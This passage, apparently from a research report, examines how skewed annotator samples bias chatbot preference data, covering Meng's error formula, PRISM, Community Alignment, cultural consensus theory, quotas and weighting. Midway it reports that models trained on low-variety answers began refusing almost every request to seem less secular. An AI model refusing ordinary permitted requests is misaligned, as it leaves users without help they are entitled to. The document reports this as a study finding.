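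A gap of 25 points is large for education. In Hanel and colleagues' analysis of the World Values Survey, the average gap between two education groups was 0.10 standard deviations. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, that is about 4 points, which would produce a bias of less than 3 points. The widest gap, on personal and sexual morality, was equivalent to about 26 points. The example is therefore close to the worst case for education, which occurs on the kind of subject where a chatbot's answer is most likely to offend. On most other subjects, a surplus of graduates would change which answer wins only if opinion was already close to even.

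The formula also assumes that graduates who become annotators have the same preferences as graduates who don't. If 65% of graduate annotators preferred A, compared with 60% of all graduates, the error would grow by 0.82 × 5, or about 4 points. Correcting the sample's education level would not eliminate this part of the error.

### More annotators of the same kind

With 1,192 annotators, as in the Indian sample, the usual margin of error on the 55.5% is about 3 points either way, and the true figure of 38.5% is far outside that range. The margin measures only random variation in who is drawn from the pool of people who sign up, not how that pool differs from the country. Recruiting 100 times as many people from the same pool would shrink the margin to 0.3 points, but the 17-point bias would remain.

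Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a general form that does not require dividing people into groups. The error of any sample average is exactly:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population, and ρ is the correlation between taking part and the answer a person would give. To derive the formula, let R be 1 for each person in the population who took part and 0 for everyone else. The sample's error equals the covariance between R and the answers, divided by f. The covariance is ρ multiplied by the standard deviations of R and of the answers, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula.

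Tiny correlations matter because the middle term can be very large. If the hypothetical country has 950 million adults, 1,192 annotators are about one adult in 800,000, and the middle term is nearly 900. With σ at 0.49, a correlation of just 0.0004 would produce the 17-point error. Recruiting ten times as many people from the same pool would divide the middle term by about 3.2 but multiply the correlation by the same amount, so the error would not change.

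Statisticians express the loss of accuracy from a skewed sample as an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate estimate on average. *Missing data as data*, an article that applies the idea to self-reported data and COVID-19 tests, gives it as approximately f / (1 − f) divided by ρ². By that measure, the 1,192 annotators give an estimate about as accurate as one from eight people picked at random.

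Meng's example is the 2016 American presidential election. Data from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a survey, suggested a correlation of roughly −0.005 between taking part and saying one would vote for Donald Trump. Meng calculated that with a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's support only as accurately as a random sample of about 400.

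India provides a more extreme case. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) compared surveys with official records of the share of Indian adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose between May and September 2021. A survey run through Facebook had about 25,000 respondents a week and overstated the share by 37 percentage points on average. Its median effective sample size was two. A telephone survey designed as a probability sample had about 2,700 respondents a week and was off by 14 points on average.

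The Facebook respondents resembled preference annotators in their schooling. About 74% had been to college, compared with 13% of Indian adults. For education alone to explain a 37-point error, the vaccination rate among the college-educated would have had to be about 61 points higher than among everyone else. That is hard to believe, so other differences must have contributed. The respondents were also mostly urban men, and people who answer a health survey may be keener on vaccines than their neighbours. Some may have claimed a vaccination they had not had, a separate kind of error that Meng's formula does not cover. A preference dataset will rarely have an error this large, because opinions about chatbot answers probably depend less on money and access than vaccination did in 2021. But developers have no official record to check preference data against, so they could easily miss an error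 of this size.

### Why similar elites make countries look alike

Even if every national sample is skewed, comparisons can still be sound when the errors affect both figures equally and so cancel out. Yang and colleagues found that this made the skewed surveys more useful for measuring changes over time and, in the United States, differences between men and women. Errors often differ in size between countries, however, so a developer can't assume that comparisons between countries will be sound.

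The table compares the hypothetical country, X, with a second one, Y, where more people are graduates and non-graduates are more secular.

| | Graduates preferring A | Others preferring A | Graduates among adults | All adults preferring A | Annotators preferring A, if 80% are graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 60% | 35% | 14% | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Country Y | 62% | 55% | 40% | 57.8% | 60.6% |
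| Gap in points | 2 | 20 | 26 | 19.3 | 5.6 |

The two populations are 19 points apart, but the annotators are only 6 points apart. Part of the gap disappears because recruitment gives both samples the same level of education, and more disappears because graduates in the two countries nearly agree. If graduates in the two countries disagreed more than other people did, the same recruitment could exaggerate the gap. That could happen if universities in one country encouraged secular views and universities in the other encouraged religious or nationalist ones.

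Online recruitment can make samples from different countries more alike in education than their populations are. In Yang and colleagues' data, 61% of adults in the United States and 13% in India were college-educated, a gap of 48 points. Among respondents to the Facebook survey, the shares were 80% and 74%, a gap of 6 points. Similarly, between 74% and 82% of Community Alignment's annotators are graduates in each of its five countries.

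It is less certain whether opinions also converge. Saucier and colleagues surveyed almost only students and still found wide differences between countries on religion, family roles and ethnic nationalism, so restricting a sample to educated people does not erase national differences. Elite recruitment also cannot easily explain why Zhang and colleagues found such similar preferences across countries in their YouGov survey, because YouGov matched each sample to its country's level of education.

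Asking students and the general public the same questions in several countries would measure the effect directly. Community Alignment already allows a rougher test, because about 180 of its Indian annotators and 120 of its Brazilian ones had no education beyond secondary school. If these two groups disagree more than Indian and Brazilian graduates do, the full dataset probably understates the difference between the countries.

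### Letting one group choose for everyone

In PRISM's third experiment, Kirk and colleagues tested how the choice of whom to ask for feedback affects people who were not asked. Ideally, they would have trained a separate model on each group's feedback. They approximated this by letting groups choose among the 21 existing models in the dataset. They repeatedly drew a group at random, found the model it rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited other people.

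Some groups contained 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn from the full sample for the United States or the United Kingdom. Others contained 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over. The team measured how well a model suited a population by its average score out of 100 and by how often people preferred it to the other models they saw with it.

When fewer people were sampled, they were more likely to choose a model that the population rated poorly. In the American sample, 100 men also tended to choose a worse model for the whole population than 100 people drawn from everyone. For any given level of satisfaction across the population, the mixed group was at least as likely as the men to choose a model that reached it. Sampling only one group tended to leave people outside it with a model they liked less.

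An average can hide harm to people left out of a sample. In the US, groups of 100 white people seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than mixed groups of 100, but their choices were worse for non-white people. A likely reason is that white people form the majority of the sample, so an all-white group finds the majority's favourite more reliably. A developer who checked only the overall score would conclude that leaving out minorities had improved the model.

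When the most popular model appeared beside three others, Americans picked it 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance, so more often than not they preferred another model. Kirk and colleagues reasonably conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone, but the 45% figure somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. The 21 models included close relatives, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which split votes between them. Some of the apparent disagreement may also come from people choosing differently from one day to the next.

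Raters' own inconsistency does not explain most of the disagreement, though. In the few cases where several people happened to score the same answer to the same prompt, their highest and lowest scores differed by 35 points on average. When one person scored the same answer twice, the difference averaged 6 points. Three people asked whether God exists, got the one-word answer "yes", and scored it 71, 17 and 17.

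The models' rankings also varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven among people born in Asia, and a model from the French company Mistral rose seven among people born in Africa. These shifts are weak evidence of cultural differences, because random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings, and people in different regions may have talked to the models about different things.

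The main experiment has the same weakness. Men may have chosen differently because they wanted different answers or because they asked different questions, and Kirk and colleagues say the experiment cannot separate the two. The national samples had only a few hundred people each, so some of the differences between groups may be due to who happened to take part. Choosing between finished models also measures preferences only roughly, since a group that dislikes all 21 has no way to ask for a better one.

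### Training on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closer to the ideal test in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific and showed each five answers to prompts about gender. They used answers from a model without safety training so that some would be offensive. Participants rated every answer on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness.

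Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale and are probably changes in odds, which would make the differences in actual ratings smaller than they sound. The regression included country, but the main results list significant effects only for gender, age, politics and ethnicity.

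The researchers then trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants, using equal amounts of data for both groups in each pair. They repeated this with seven language models of different designs and used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to score the results.

| Models compared | Quality scored | Difference, in percentage points |
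|---|---|---|
| Trained on women's ratings rather than men's | Toxicity | 3.5 lower |
| Trained on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 4.9 higher |
| Trained on white participants' ratings rather than Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 4.6 higher |

All three differences were statistically significant, so the choice of annotators does affect the trained model. But the differences are fairly small, given that the experiment replaced one group entirely with another. A real sample is usually only partly skewed. If the effect grows in proportion to a group's share, a sample that was 69% men instead of 50% would raise toxicity by 0.19 × 3.5, or about 0.7 points.

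How Ali and colleagues combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points. Replacing the separate ratings of each answer with the majority's rating shrank that reduction to 16 points, and the 8-point difference is more than twice the gap between models trained on women's and men's ratings. Using only answers on which all raters agreed gave a reduction of 4 points, but raters disagreed about 85% of the answers, so little training data remained. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all. A developer who recruits diverse annotators and then takes a majority vote may therefore lose much of the benefit of that diversity.

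Black and conservative participants rated the answers higher for emotional awareness, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Generous ratings may leave less contrast between good and bad answers, which would give a model less to learn from. The lower scores could also come from the scorer, GPT-4o mini. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but if it and the experts share a liberal, white idea of what emotional awareness sounds like, a model that had learned a different idea perfectly would lose points. Having Black and conservative participants score the finished models would show which explanation is right.

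Ali and colleagues did not train separate models on American and German ratings, so their study provides little evidence about national cultures. Its prompts also covered only gender, and both countries are rich and Western. Czolgowski and Iyasele improved their Polish model's fit by training on survey answers, which suggests that data from particular countries can change a model. A fair estimate for preference data would require separate models trained on, say, Indian and French choices about bereavement, with people in both countries judging the results.

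### Answers that nobody was offered

Even a perfect sample of annotators can produce a dataset that misses what people want, because annotators can choose only among the answers they see. Developers usually get these answers by asking a model the same question several times. The model picks its words partly at random, so the wording varies, but the answers often express the same values. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o reply four times to someone who was procrastinating and wanted to chat, every reply began "Of course!" and asked what was on the person's mind.

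On average across the 21 models tested, only 15% of such sets of four included a traditional answer, and 30% included one expressing survival values. If each answer has the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance is about 4%. A developer would then need about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of getting at least one traditional answer, which is more than an annotator will read for a question about grief. Changing the temperature didn't reliably help, since more random wording doesn't necessarily bring in different values.

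As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. In their version, a single model writes all four answers together, after an instruction to make them "represent diverse values". The model can draw on the earlier answers as it writes each new one, so it can avoid repeating them. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither value. One of GPT-4o's new replies to the procrastinator suggested talking through the task, another proposed starting with just five minutes of work, and another praised slowing down.

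To see whether this affects training, the team took about 5,500 opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate responses. The first came from repeatedly sampling a single Llama model, the second was PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third came from the same Llama model with negatively correlated sampling. GPT-4o then simulated an annotator who always prefers one value, such as tradition, and picked the best answer to each prompt.

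The team trained two Llama models on these choices and had GPT-4o compare their new answers with the original models' answers. A win rate of 50% means that the training did not move the model towards the value at all. These are the results for the larger Llama model, trained with direct preference optimization:

| Value preferred | One model, repeated sampling | 21 models | One model, negatively correlated sampling |
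|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

The imaginary annotator in the first row always chose the most traditional answer across thousands of prompts, and the model learned nothing from those choices. Adding 20 more models barely helped because they lean the same way, but varied answers from a single model made a large difference.

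Zhang and colleagues summarise the win rates after training as around 70–90%, but some were lower. The larger model reached only 55–64% for secular-rational values, depending on the method, perhaps because its answers already leaned that way. The team also tried putting ten examples in the prompt instead of training. For survival values, this gave the smaller model a win rate of 43% even with varied answers, so the model moved slightly in the wrong direction.

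Some training failed badly when the answers lacked variety. When the team used a form of reinforcement learning to reward traditional or survival values, models trained on the two ordinary sets tended to start refusing requests. Some of those trained on PRISM's short original answers replied "no" to almost everything, and the team had to strengthen the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With no properly traditional answers to learn from, refusing was apparently the easiest way for the models to seem less secular.

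No people took part in this training experiment. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so its mistakes would affect both steps. The experiment can still show that candidate responses limit what a model can learn, because GPT-4o judged all three sets, but it doesn't show that devout people would like the resulting models. The definition given to GPT-4o links survival values to an ethnocentric outlook and low tolerance, and someone who just puts a secure income first might not recognise themselves in it.

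Negatively correlated sampling also relies on the language model to write the options, and its version of a traditional answer may sound false to people who hold traditional values. A Hindu family in mourning might see one secular answer, one vaguely spiritual one and one that assumes they are Christian. In the small study that preceded their survey, Zhang and colleagues let participants describe a better answer when none of the options suited them. Adding that choice to ordinary annotation would take some time, but it would show developers which answers are missing. The team also suggests generating answers in other languages and translating them, since some models give more traditional answers in Hindi.

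The choice of annotators matters more when the answers they compare express different values. Suppose both answers about grief are secular, and 52% of graduates and 50% of other people prefer the first. A sample with 82% graduates instead of 14% then has a bias of only 1.4 points, because the two groups barely disagree. If one answer is religious instead, and the figures become 60% and 35%, the bias returns to 17 points. A developer who starts offering annotators answers that express different values therefore needs a more representative sample.

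## Should annotators give their own preferences or describe their culture's?

The answer depends on what the developer wants to know. An annotator in a devout town might compare a religious and a secular answer to a question about grief. If the developer asks which she prefers, she is a respondent, who speaks only for herself. If the developer asks which is more typical of her town, she is an informant, who reports on other people. If she is an atheist, she may correctly choose the secular answer to the first question and the religious answer to the second.

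The two questions need different samples. With respondents, the developer wants to measure how people differ, so the sample has to be large and varied. A developer needs about 1,000 randomly chosen adults to estimate, within 3 percentage points, what share prefer the religious answer. A few knowledgeable informants are enough to report a custom, such as what colour mourners wear. Informants don't have to be typical themselves, so a funeral director might be an excellent informant about mourning even if their own preferences are very unusual.

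### Recovering a lost answer key

Anthropologists often work with a handful of informants and need to tell which of them are knowledgeable. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed cultural consensus theory for this purpose. A researcher who knows neither the right answers nor how much each informant knows can use it to estimate both from the same interviews. The University of Manchester's guide to the method, *cultural consensus analysis*, compares this to losing the answer key to a test and recovering it from the papers of the best-informed people.

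The method works because people who know the answers agree with one another, while people who are guessing agree only by chance. Give each informant a competence D, the probability that they know the answer to any one question. If they don't know, they guess evenly among the L options. Two informants, i and j, both know the answer with probability DᵢDⱼ, and then they always match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match with probability 1/L. So:

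chance of a match = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L

For yes-or-no questions, L is 2, and the formula rearranges to DᵢDⱼ = (2 × match rate) − 1. A researcher can calculate the match rate without knowing any of the correct answers.

Suppose three women from one town answer 100 yes-or-no questions about local mourning customs.

| Pair | Matching answers out of 100 | Product of their competences |
|---|---|---|
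| Asha and Bina | 77 | 0.54 |
| Asha and Chandra | 68 | 0.36 |
| Bina and Chandra | 62 | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives Asha's competence squared: 0.54 × 0.36 / 0.24 = 0.81. Her competence is therefore 0.9, which makes Bina's 0.6 and Chandra's 0.4. Including lucky guesses, they answer 95%, 80% and 70% of the questions correctly.

Under these estimates, a minority answer can be more likely to be correct than the majority's. Suppose Asha says that a bereaved family skips the next festival, and the other two say it doesn't. If Asha is right, the probability of this pattern of answers is 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.057. If she is wrong, it is 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.028. Unless there was some reason to doubt her beforehand, Asha's answer is about twice as likely to be correct as the majority's.

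*Culture as Consensus* reports good results from as few as four informants in familiar domains. The number needed depends on how much the informants know and how sure the researcher wants to be, not on the size of the country. A majority vote among nine informants will get about 95% of yes-or-no questions right if each has a competence of 0.5, and a vote among five will get about 97% right if each has a competence of 0.7.

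### When there is no single answer key

All of this assumes that one set of correct answers applies to the whole panel and that informants answer independently. Three informants are too few to test the first assumption, because three competences will usually fit three pairwise match rates. Four informants produce six match rates, which four competences may fail to fit. With larger panels, researchers use factor analysis to look for separate patterns of agreement. They commonly accept a single set of answers if the strongest pattern accounts for at least three times as much variation as the next one and no informant's estimated competence is negative.

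That rule is quite lenient. Suppose half the panel belongs to one religious community and half to another, everyone is equally competent, and the two communities' answer keys agree on a share s of the yes-or-no questions. The strongest pattern is then s / (1 − s) times as large as the next. If the communities agree on 75% of the questions, the ratio is 3. They could therefore differ on a quarter of their mourning customs and still pass as one culture, and small chance differences in who joined the panel would decide the disputed answers.

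Contested values are a bigger problem. If 55% of adults prefer a religious answer and 45% prefer a secular one, there is no correct answer to recover. A developer who applied the model to people's own preferences would treat the minority's disagreement as ignorance and give their answers less weight. The atheist in the devout town would look like a poor informant even if she knew her neighbours' views perfectly, because nobody had asked her what they thought.

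The members of a panel can also be too similar to reveal a disagreement. In Community Alignment's Indian sample, 82% of annotators were graduates. Three people picked at random from this sample would all be graduates 55% of the time, and five would all be graduates 37% of the time. If graduates share a mistaken idea of how villagers mourn, their agreement will look like competence. Even a panel of three drawn at random from the whole population will, about half the time, include nobody from a minority that makes up 20% of that population.

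### What small panels agree on

Panels this small are common in work on culture and language models. *CAReDiO* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used them to check synthetic training data about 15 cultures. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of answers to 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) tested how chatbots behave with users from 12 countries.

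| Study | Annotators | What they judged | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Three natives per country | How well a text fits the culture's mainstream values | 85% for pairs, 65–70% for all three |
| Guo and colleagues | Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese, plus nine who re-rated a sample | How good and culturally appropriate an answer is | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| Ayad and colleagues | At least five per country, 60 in all | Whether a chatbot shows an unwanted behaviour | 0.10 (France) to 0.54 (Nigeria) |

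In the last two rows, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The annotators in the first row were informants. A vendor recruited them across ages and genders, and they trained with a detailed scoring guide. But the two agreement figures can't both describe exact matches on the same texts. If all three annotators agreed on 70% of texts and two of the three agreed on the rest, the average pair would agree 80% of the time, not 85%. The scores by country are 0.85 for China, 0.71 for Poland and 0.68 for Japan, so the 85% may describe China alone. Yao and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to cultural differences, but they settle each case by majority vote, which removes those differences from the final label.

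The team cites cultural consensus theory for its method of creating the training data, but uses language models as the informants. One model plays 15 ordinary citizens and several cultural experts and researchers, and the method favours the responses that these characters find most representative. In a preliminary test, individual characters played by GPT-5, an OpenAI model, picked a country's most common survey answer 58.6% of the time, and the consensus of seven characters did so 59.9% of the time. If seven independent informants were each right 58.6% of the time on equally hard yes-or-no questions, their majority would be right about 68% of the time. The characters evidently share most of their errors, as expected when a single model plays them all, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

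A simpler explanation for the high agreement in *CARE* is that annotators had a reference answer to rely on and instructions to score any response containing wrong information below 6 out of 10. Two people who compare a text with the same reference will usually agree. The annotators agreed closely even on questions of opinion, where one might expect natives to differ. For Arab culture, the agreement figure is also based on a single extra annotator, who re-rated answers to 75 questions.

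Apart from five Japanese workers who had lived abroad, these annotators were international students. Guo and colleagues checked how much such people know by asking native annotators which questions they could answer without looking anything up. They could answer between 87% and 100% of the questions on social norms and everyday common sense in all three cultures. On proverbs, slang and other language questions, they could answer 56% of the Chinese questions, 23% of the Japanese and 20% of the Arabic. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that a panel that is competent on one subject is also competent on another.

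Ayad and colleagues asked for people's own judgments, so their annotators were respondents, but the panels were of a size suited to informants. One question was whether a chatbot that helps with a practical task also endorses the delusional belief behind it. Agreement within countries was often poor, at 0.13 in India and 0.15 in the United Kingdom. The team still treated each country's most common label as its culture's view, and reported that cultures gave opposite labels on four of 11 questions.

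Some of those contrasts may be chance. If 60% of a country's people would say yes, a majority of five people picked at random will say no 32% of the time. Annotators in different countries also judged different scenarios, because a language model wrote a separate set for each country. A Nigerian panel could look stricter than a French one because its scenarios were more blatant. Ayad and colleagues suggest that agreement scores were low because people within some cultures interpret the behaviours differently. If so, those countries have no shared view for a five-person label to represent.

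### Asking a skewed sample about everyone else

Some developers ask about typical values because they can't recruit a representative sample. Agarwal and colleagues did this when they tested models trained on PLURAL, their synthetic preference data. They recruited 176 evaluators through Prolific (68 in India, 75 in Brazil and 33 in Japan). For each of ten prompts, each evaluator chose which of two answers was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country.

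The evaluators preferred the PLURAL-trained model to the original 66% of the time. The figure was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where it was not significantly better than chance. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, the PLURAL model won 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil. The evaluation used the 36 prompts on which an automatic judge had found the widest gap between the two models, so the margins on ordinary questions would probably be smaller.

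In India, 78% of the evaluators were men, 76% were under 30, and none was 60 or older. The team reasoned that they could still judge what is typical of the country. That is plausible up to a point, since a young man can know his grandmother's values without sharing them. Agarwal and colleagues say that the wording reduces the sampling bias but doesn't eliminate it. How much it helps depends on how well people know their compatriots' views.

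People sometimes misjudge what others in their culture prefer. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) asked 500 young married men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. In private, 87% said yes. Each man also guessed how many of the others in his session had said yes, and the average guess was 63%. About three-quarters of the men guessed too low. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. People keep quiet about a view they think is unpopular, and their silence makes it look unpopular to everyone else.

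The average guess was still above half, so asking which view was typical might have identified the majority view, but not the size of the majority. The risk of error is greater when opinion is more evenly split. If 60% of men had supported women working and their compatriots had underestimated that share by the same 24 points, the average guess would have been 36%, and most informants would have named the minority view as typical. A larger panel wouldn't fix this, because its members would share the mistake. Applying cultural consensus theory would make it worse by scoring them all as competent.

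People can also make the opposite error and assume that others think as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A panel of young men would then report young men's values as the country's, which would bring back the skew that the question was meant to avoid.

The evaluators' comments don't settle whether either error affected PLURAL's results. Some called the trained model's answers "quintessentially Indian" or praised their "traditional Japanese virtues". Those descriptions may be accurate, or young evaluators may have picked whatever sounded most like their grandparents. The team could have checked by asking evaluators to guess how their country had answered a few questions in the Integrated Values Survey. If they had guessed well, the 66% would be much more convincing.

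### When a perceived norm is worth knowing

A defender of informants can reply that a mistaken belief about other people still affects how people behave. The Riyadh experiment supports this. When the researchers told some of the men how many others had said yes, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from 23% to 32%. Some of them had apparently held back because of opposition that was mostly imaginary.

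A chatbot helping a woman in Riyadh tell her in-laws about a new job should know what her relatives expect the neighbours to think, even if most of the neighbours privately approve. This fits Schwartz's argument that a society's culture lies in the pressures people face, not in their private opinions. For this kind of advice, an informant who describes the culture well may be more useful than an accurate poll of personal preferences.

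A few informants can also teach a model a fair amount. Training on *CARE* raised a small Llama model's average score on questions about Chinese culture from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 10. Another language model scored each answer against a human-written reference, so the gain reflects better knowledge of what the informants considered correct. It doesn't show that people in China would prefer the new answers.

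The reply has limits. If the woman asks what Saudi men think about wives working, a chatbot trained only on perceived norms may overstate how many object. It would then spread the false belief that held some of the men back. The perceived norm may also be irrelevant when someone simply wants comfort after a death, because the chatbot is talking to the mourner, not the neighbours. Developers can handle all three cases only if the dataset keeps what people prefer separate from what they believe others prefer.

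### How informants supply stereotypes

Asking annotators what is typical of their country encourages them to think about what sets it apart. Suppose 20% of families in one country consult an astrologer before arranging a funeral, compared with 2% elsewhere. An annotator might well mention the custom because it is so much more common there, even though most families don't follow it. A model trained on that answer could suggest an astrologer to people who would find the idea absurd or insulting.

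Some methods encourage a focus on what is distinctive about a culture. *CAReDiO* instructs the model to emphasise points that are "distinctive and unique" to a country and shows it answers from other countries for contrast. It also asks for widely accepted views, which should keep out the rarest customs, but the two aims can conflict. In *CARE*, the students searched online forums for ideas, using phrases such as "culture shock" and "most surprised abroad". Such searches turn up customs that locals overlook, but they also favour whatever surprises people who travel.

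Zhou and colleagues argue that projects which collect statements of the form "in this group, this belief is widely accepted" from online discussions mainly collect stereotypes. Their example is the word "pop", which many people in the American Midwest use for fizzy drinks. Saying "pop" is evidence that a person comes from there. But the idea that Midwesterners say "pop" is also cultural knowledge, and people who have never been to the Midwest can repeat it. An informant's report may likewise come from watching the neighbours or from hearing what others say about them. Of the 57 papers Zhou and colleagues reviewed, 14% listed the risk of collecting stereotypes as a limitation.

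Informants can remove stereotypes as well as supply them. While building *CARE*, Guo and colleagues rejected an existing dataset entry as inaccurate or overgeneralised because it stated that people in China commonly drink soup after the main dish. A native speaker is well placed to notice a claim like that, especially if the instructions ask for exceptions.

Developers could get better reports by asking for a number instead of asking what is "typical". For example, they could ask, "Out of 100 adults in your district, how many would prefer this answer?" An informant could then say that opinion is divided, or that a famous custom is rare. Developers could also ask annotators to predict how the other annotators from their country will choose, and compare the predictions with the actual choices. This would identify the better informants without assuming that everyone in the country would give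 the same answers, and it would reveal any misjudgment shared by the whole panel. But it would only test how well annotators know other people on the same platform, and someone who predicts them accurately may still be wrong about people who never signed up.

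## Can quotas, weighting or national surveys repair the sample?

Quotas, weighting and national surveys can repair part of the sample. Quotas and weighting correct imbalances in traits that the developer has recorded, such as age or schooling, if enough people with each trait took part and they resemble the people with that trait who didn't. National surveys reach many people whom annotation platforms miss, but their questions are about life in general, so someone still has to work out what the answers imply about how a chatbot should reply.

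### Choosing a balanced subset

After collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues looked for a subset of annotators that came closer to their targets. They used a selection algorithm from *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021), designed for panels of ordinary people who advise on public policy. Organisers want the panel to match the population and every volunteer to have a similar chance of selection. These aims conflict when some groups volunteer less than others. If 300 men and 100 women volunteer for 40 places split evenly by gender, each woman has a 20% chance of selection and each man has less than 7%.

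With several quotas at once, a simple procedure may give someone almost no chance of selection because their combination of traits is hard to fit in. The algorithm instead chooses at random among panels that meet every quota, with probabilities set to make people's chances as equal as the quotas allow. One common version, leximin, raises the lowest chance as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on.

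For Community Alignment, the algorithm picked 2,215 of the 3,603 annotators: 775 in India, 575 in Brazil, 350 in the United States, 290 in Italy and 225 in France. These subsets came within 5 percentage points of the targets for age, gender and ethnicity, except that the share of over-55s in France and Italy was up to 10 points off.

The share of graduates changed little, falling from 82% to 74% in India and rising from 77% to 79% in France. A quota can only choose among people who took part, and the Indian sample had about 200 annotators known not to be graduates. About 14% of Indian adults have degrees, so a subset that matched the country would be roughly 86% non-graduates and could hold only about 230 people. The team's target was users of generative AI, who are probably better educated, so it would have needed a smaller share of non-graduates. But the Indian subset already included about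 174 of the 178 annotators with no more than secondary schooling, so there was almost nobody left to add.

Zhang and colleagues had meant to balance education too but couldn't, so they warn readers not to treat the "balanced" subsets as fully representative.

Meeting a quota for each trait does not guarantee the right mix of traits. A panel of 50 young men and 50 older women is half female and half young but has no young women. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) warns that selection procedures can systematically exclude such combinations. Quotas also reward people for lying about scarce traits, and annotators who want paid work have an obvious reason to do so. According to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), the leximin selection algorithm lets volunteers guarantee themselves a place by misreporting their traits.

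### Counting some people more heavily

Weighting keeps everyone in the dataset but changes how much each person counts. A person's weight is usually their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. The table gives the weights for the earlier grief example, in which 60% of graduates and 35% of other adults preferred the secular response, A.

| | Graduates | Everyone else |
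|---|---|---|
| Number of annotators | 977 | 215 |
| Share of annotators | 82% | 18% |
| Share of adults | 14% | 86% |
| Weight | 0.17 | 4.8 |

Each non-graduate now counts as much as 28 graduates. If the non-graduates who took part are typical of other non-graduates, weighting lowers estimated support for A from 55.5% to the correct 38.5%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends mostly on 215 people. Survey statisticians measure this loss with a formula based on work that *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* traces to Leslie Kish in 1965:

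effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

Here the effective sample size is about 290, so the margin of error grows from about 3 points to nearly 6. This figure covers only the loss from uneven weights, while Meng's measure also includes bias.

Now suppose the non-graduates who took part are unusual because they read English, own a computer and signed up for online work. Of these participants, 50% prefer A, compared with 35% of non-graduates generally. The sample then puts support for A at 58% before weighting and 51% after, while the true figure is 38.5%. Weighting removes about a third of the error, but a model trained on the weighted choices would still learn to favour the answer most adults reject.

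Results from real surveys are similar. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) tested many ways of adjusting opt-in samples of up to 8,000 interviews against 24 benchmarks. The best method reduced the average error from 8.4 to 6 percentage points. The report also describes two earlier studies in which weighting by demographic traits often barely reduced the error and sometimes increased it. Some of the remaining error may come from how people answered rather than from who took part. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) cites evidence that opt-in surveys contain a good deal of measurement error. Giving a careless answer more weight increases its effect on the result without correcting it.

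The same formula works for training data. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested it on 3,000 tweets that many people had labelled as offensive or not. They simulated a population in which half the people were quick to take offence and half were slow. They randomly removed half the labels from the group that was quick to take offence, then duplicated that group's remaining labels to make up for the loss.

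A model trained on the repaired labels predicted how many people would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on the full set. For hate speech, which was much rarer, the repair clearly helped only on tweets that divided opinion. Eckman and colleagues removed labels at random, so those that remained were typical of their group and suitable for weighting. With real recruitment, the labels collected may not be typical.

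A developer also has to decide which population to weight towards. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of 1,999 AI users, weights its answers to estimates of the AI-user population and argues that matching them to all adults would add bias. In the grief example, if graduates were two-thirds of chatbot users, and users had the same preferences as other people with their level of education, weighting the annotators' choices to users would give the secular answer 52% support. Weighting the same choices to all adults would favour the religious answer.

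### Quotas and weights in training

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) compared the two repairs on PRISM. They set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet all seven sets of quotas had 145 people, drawn from 1,394.

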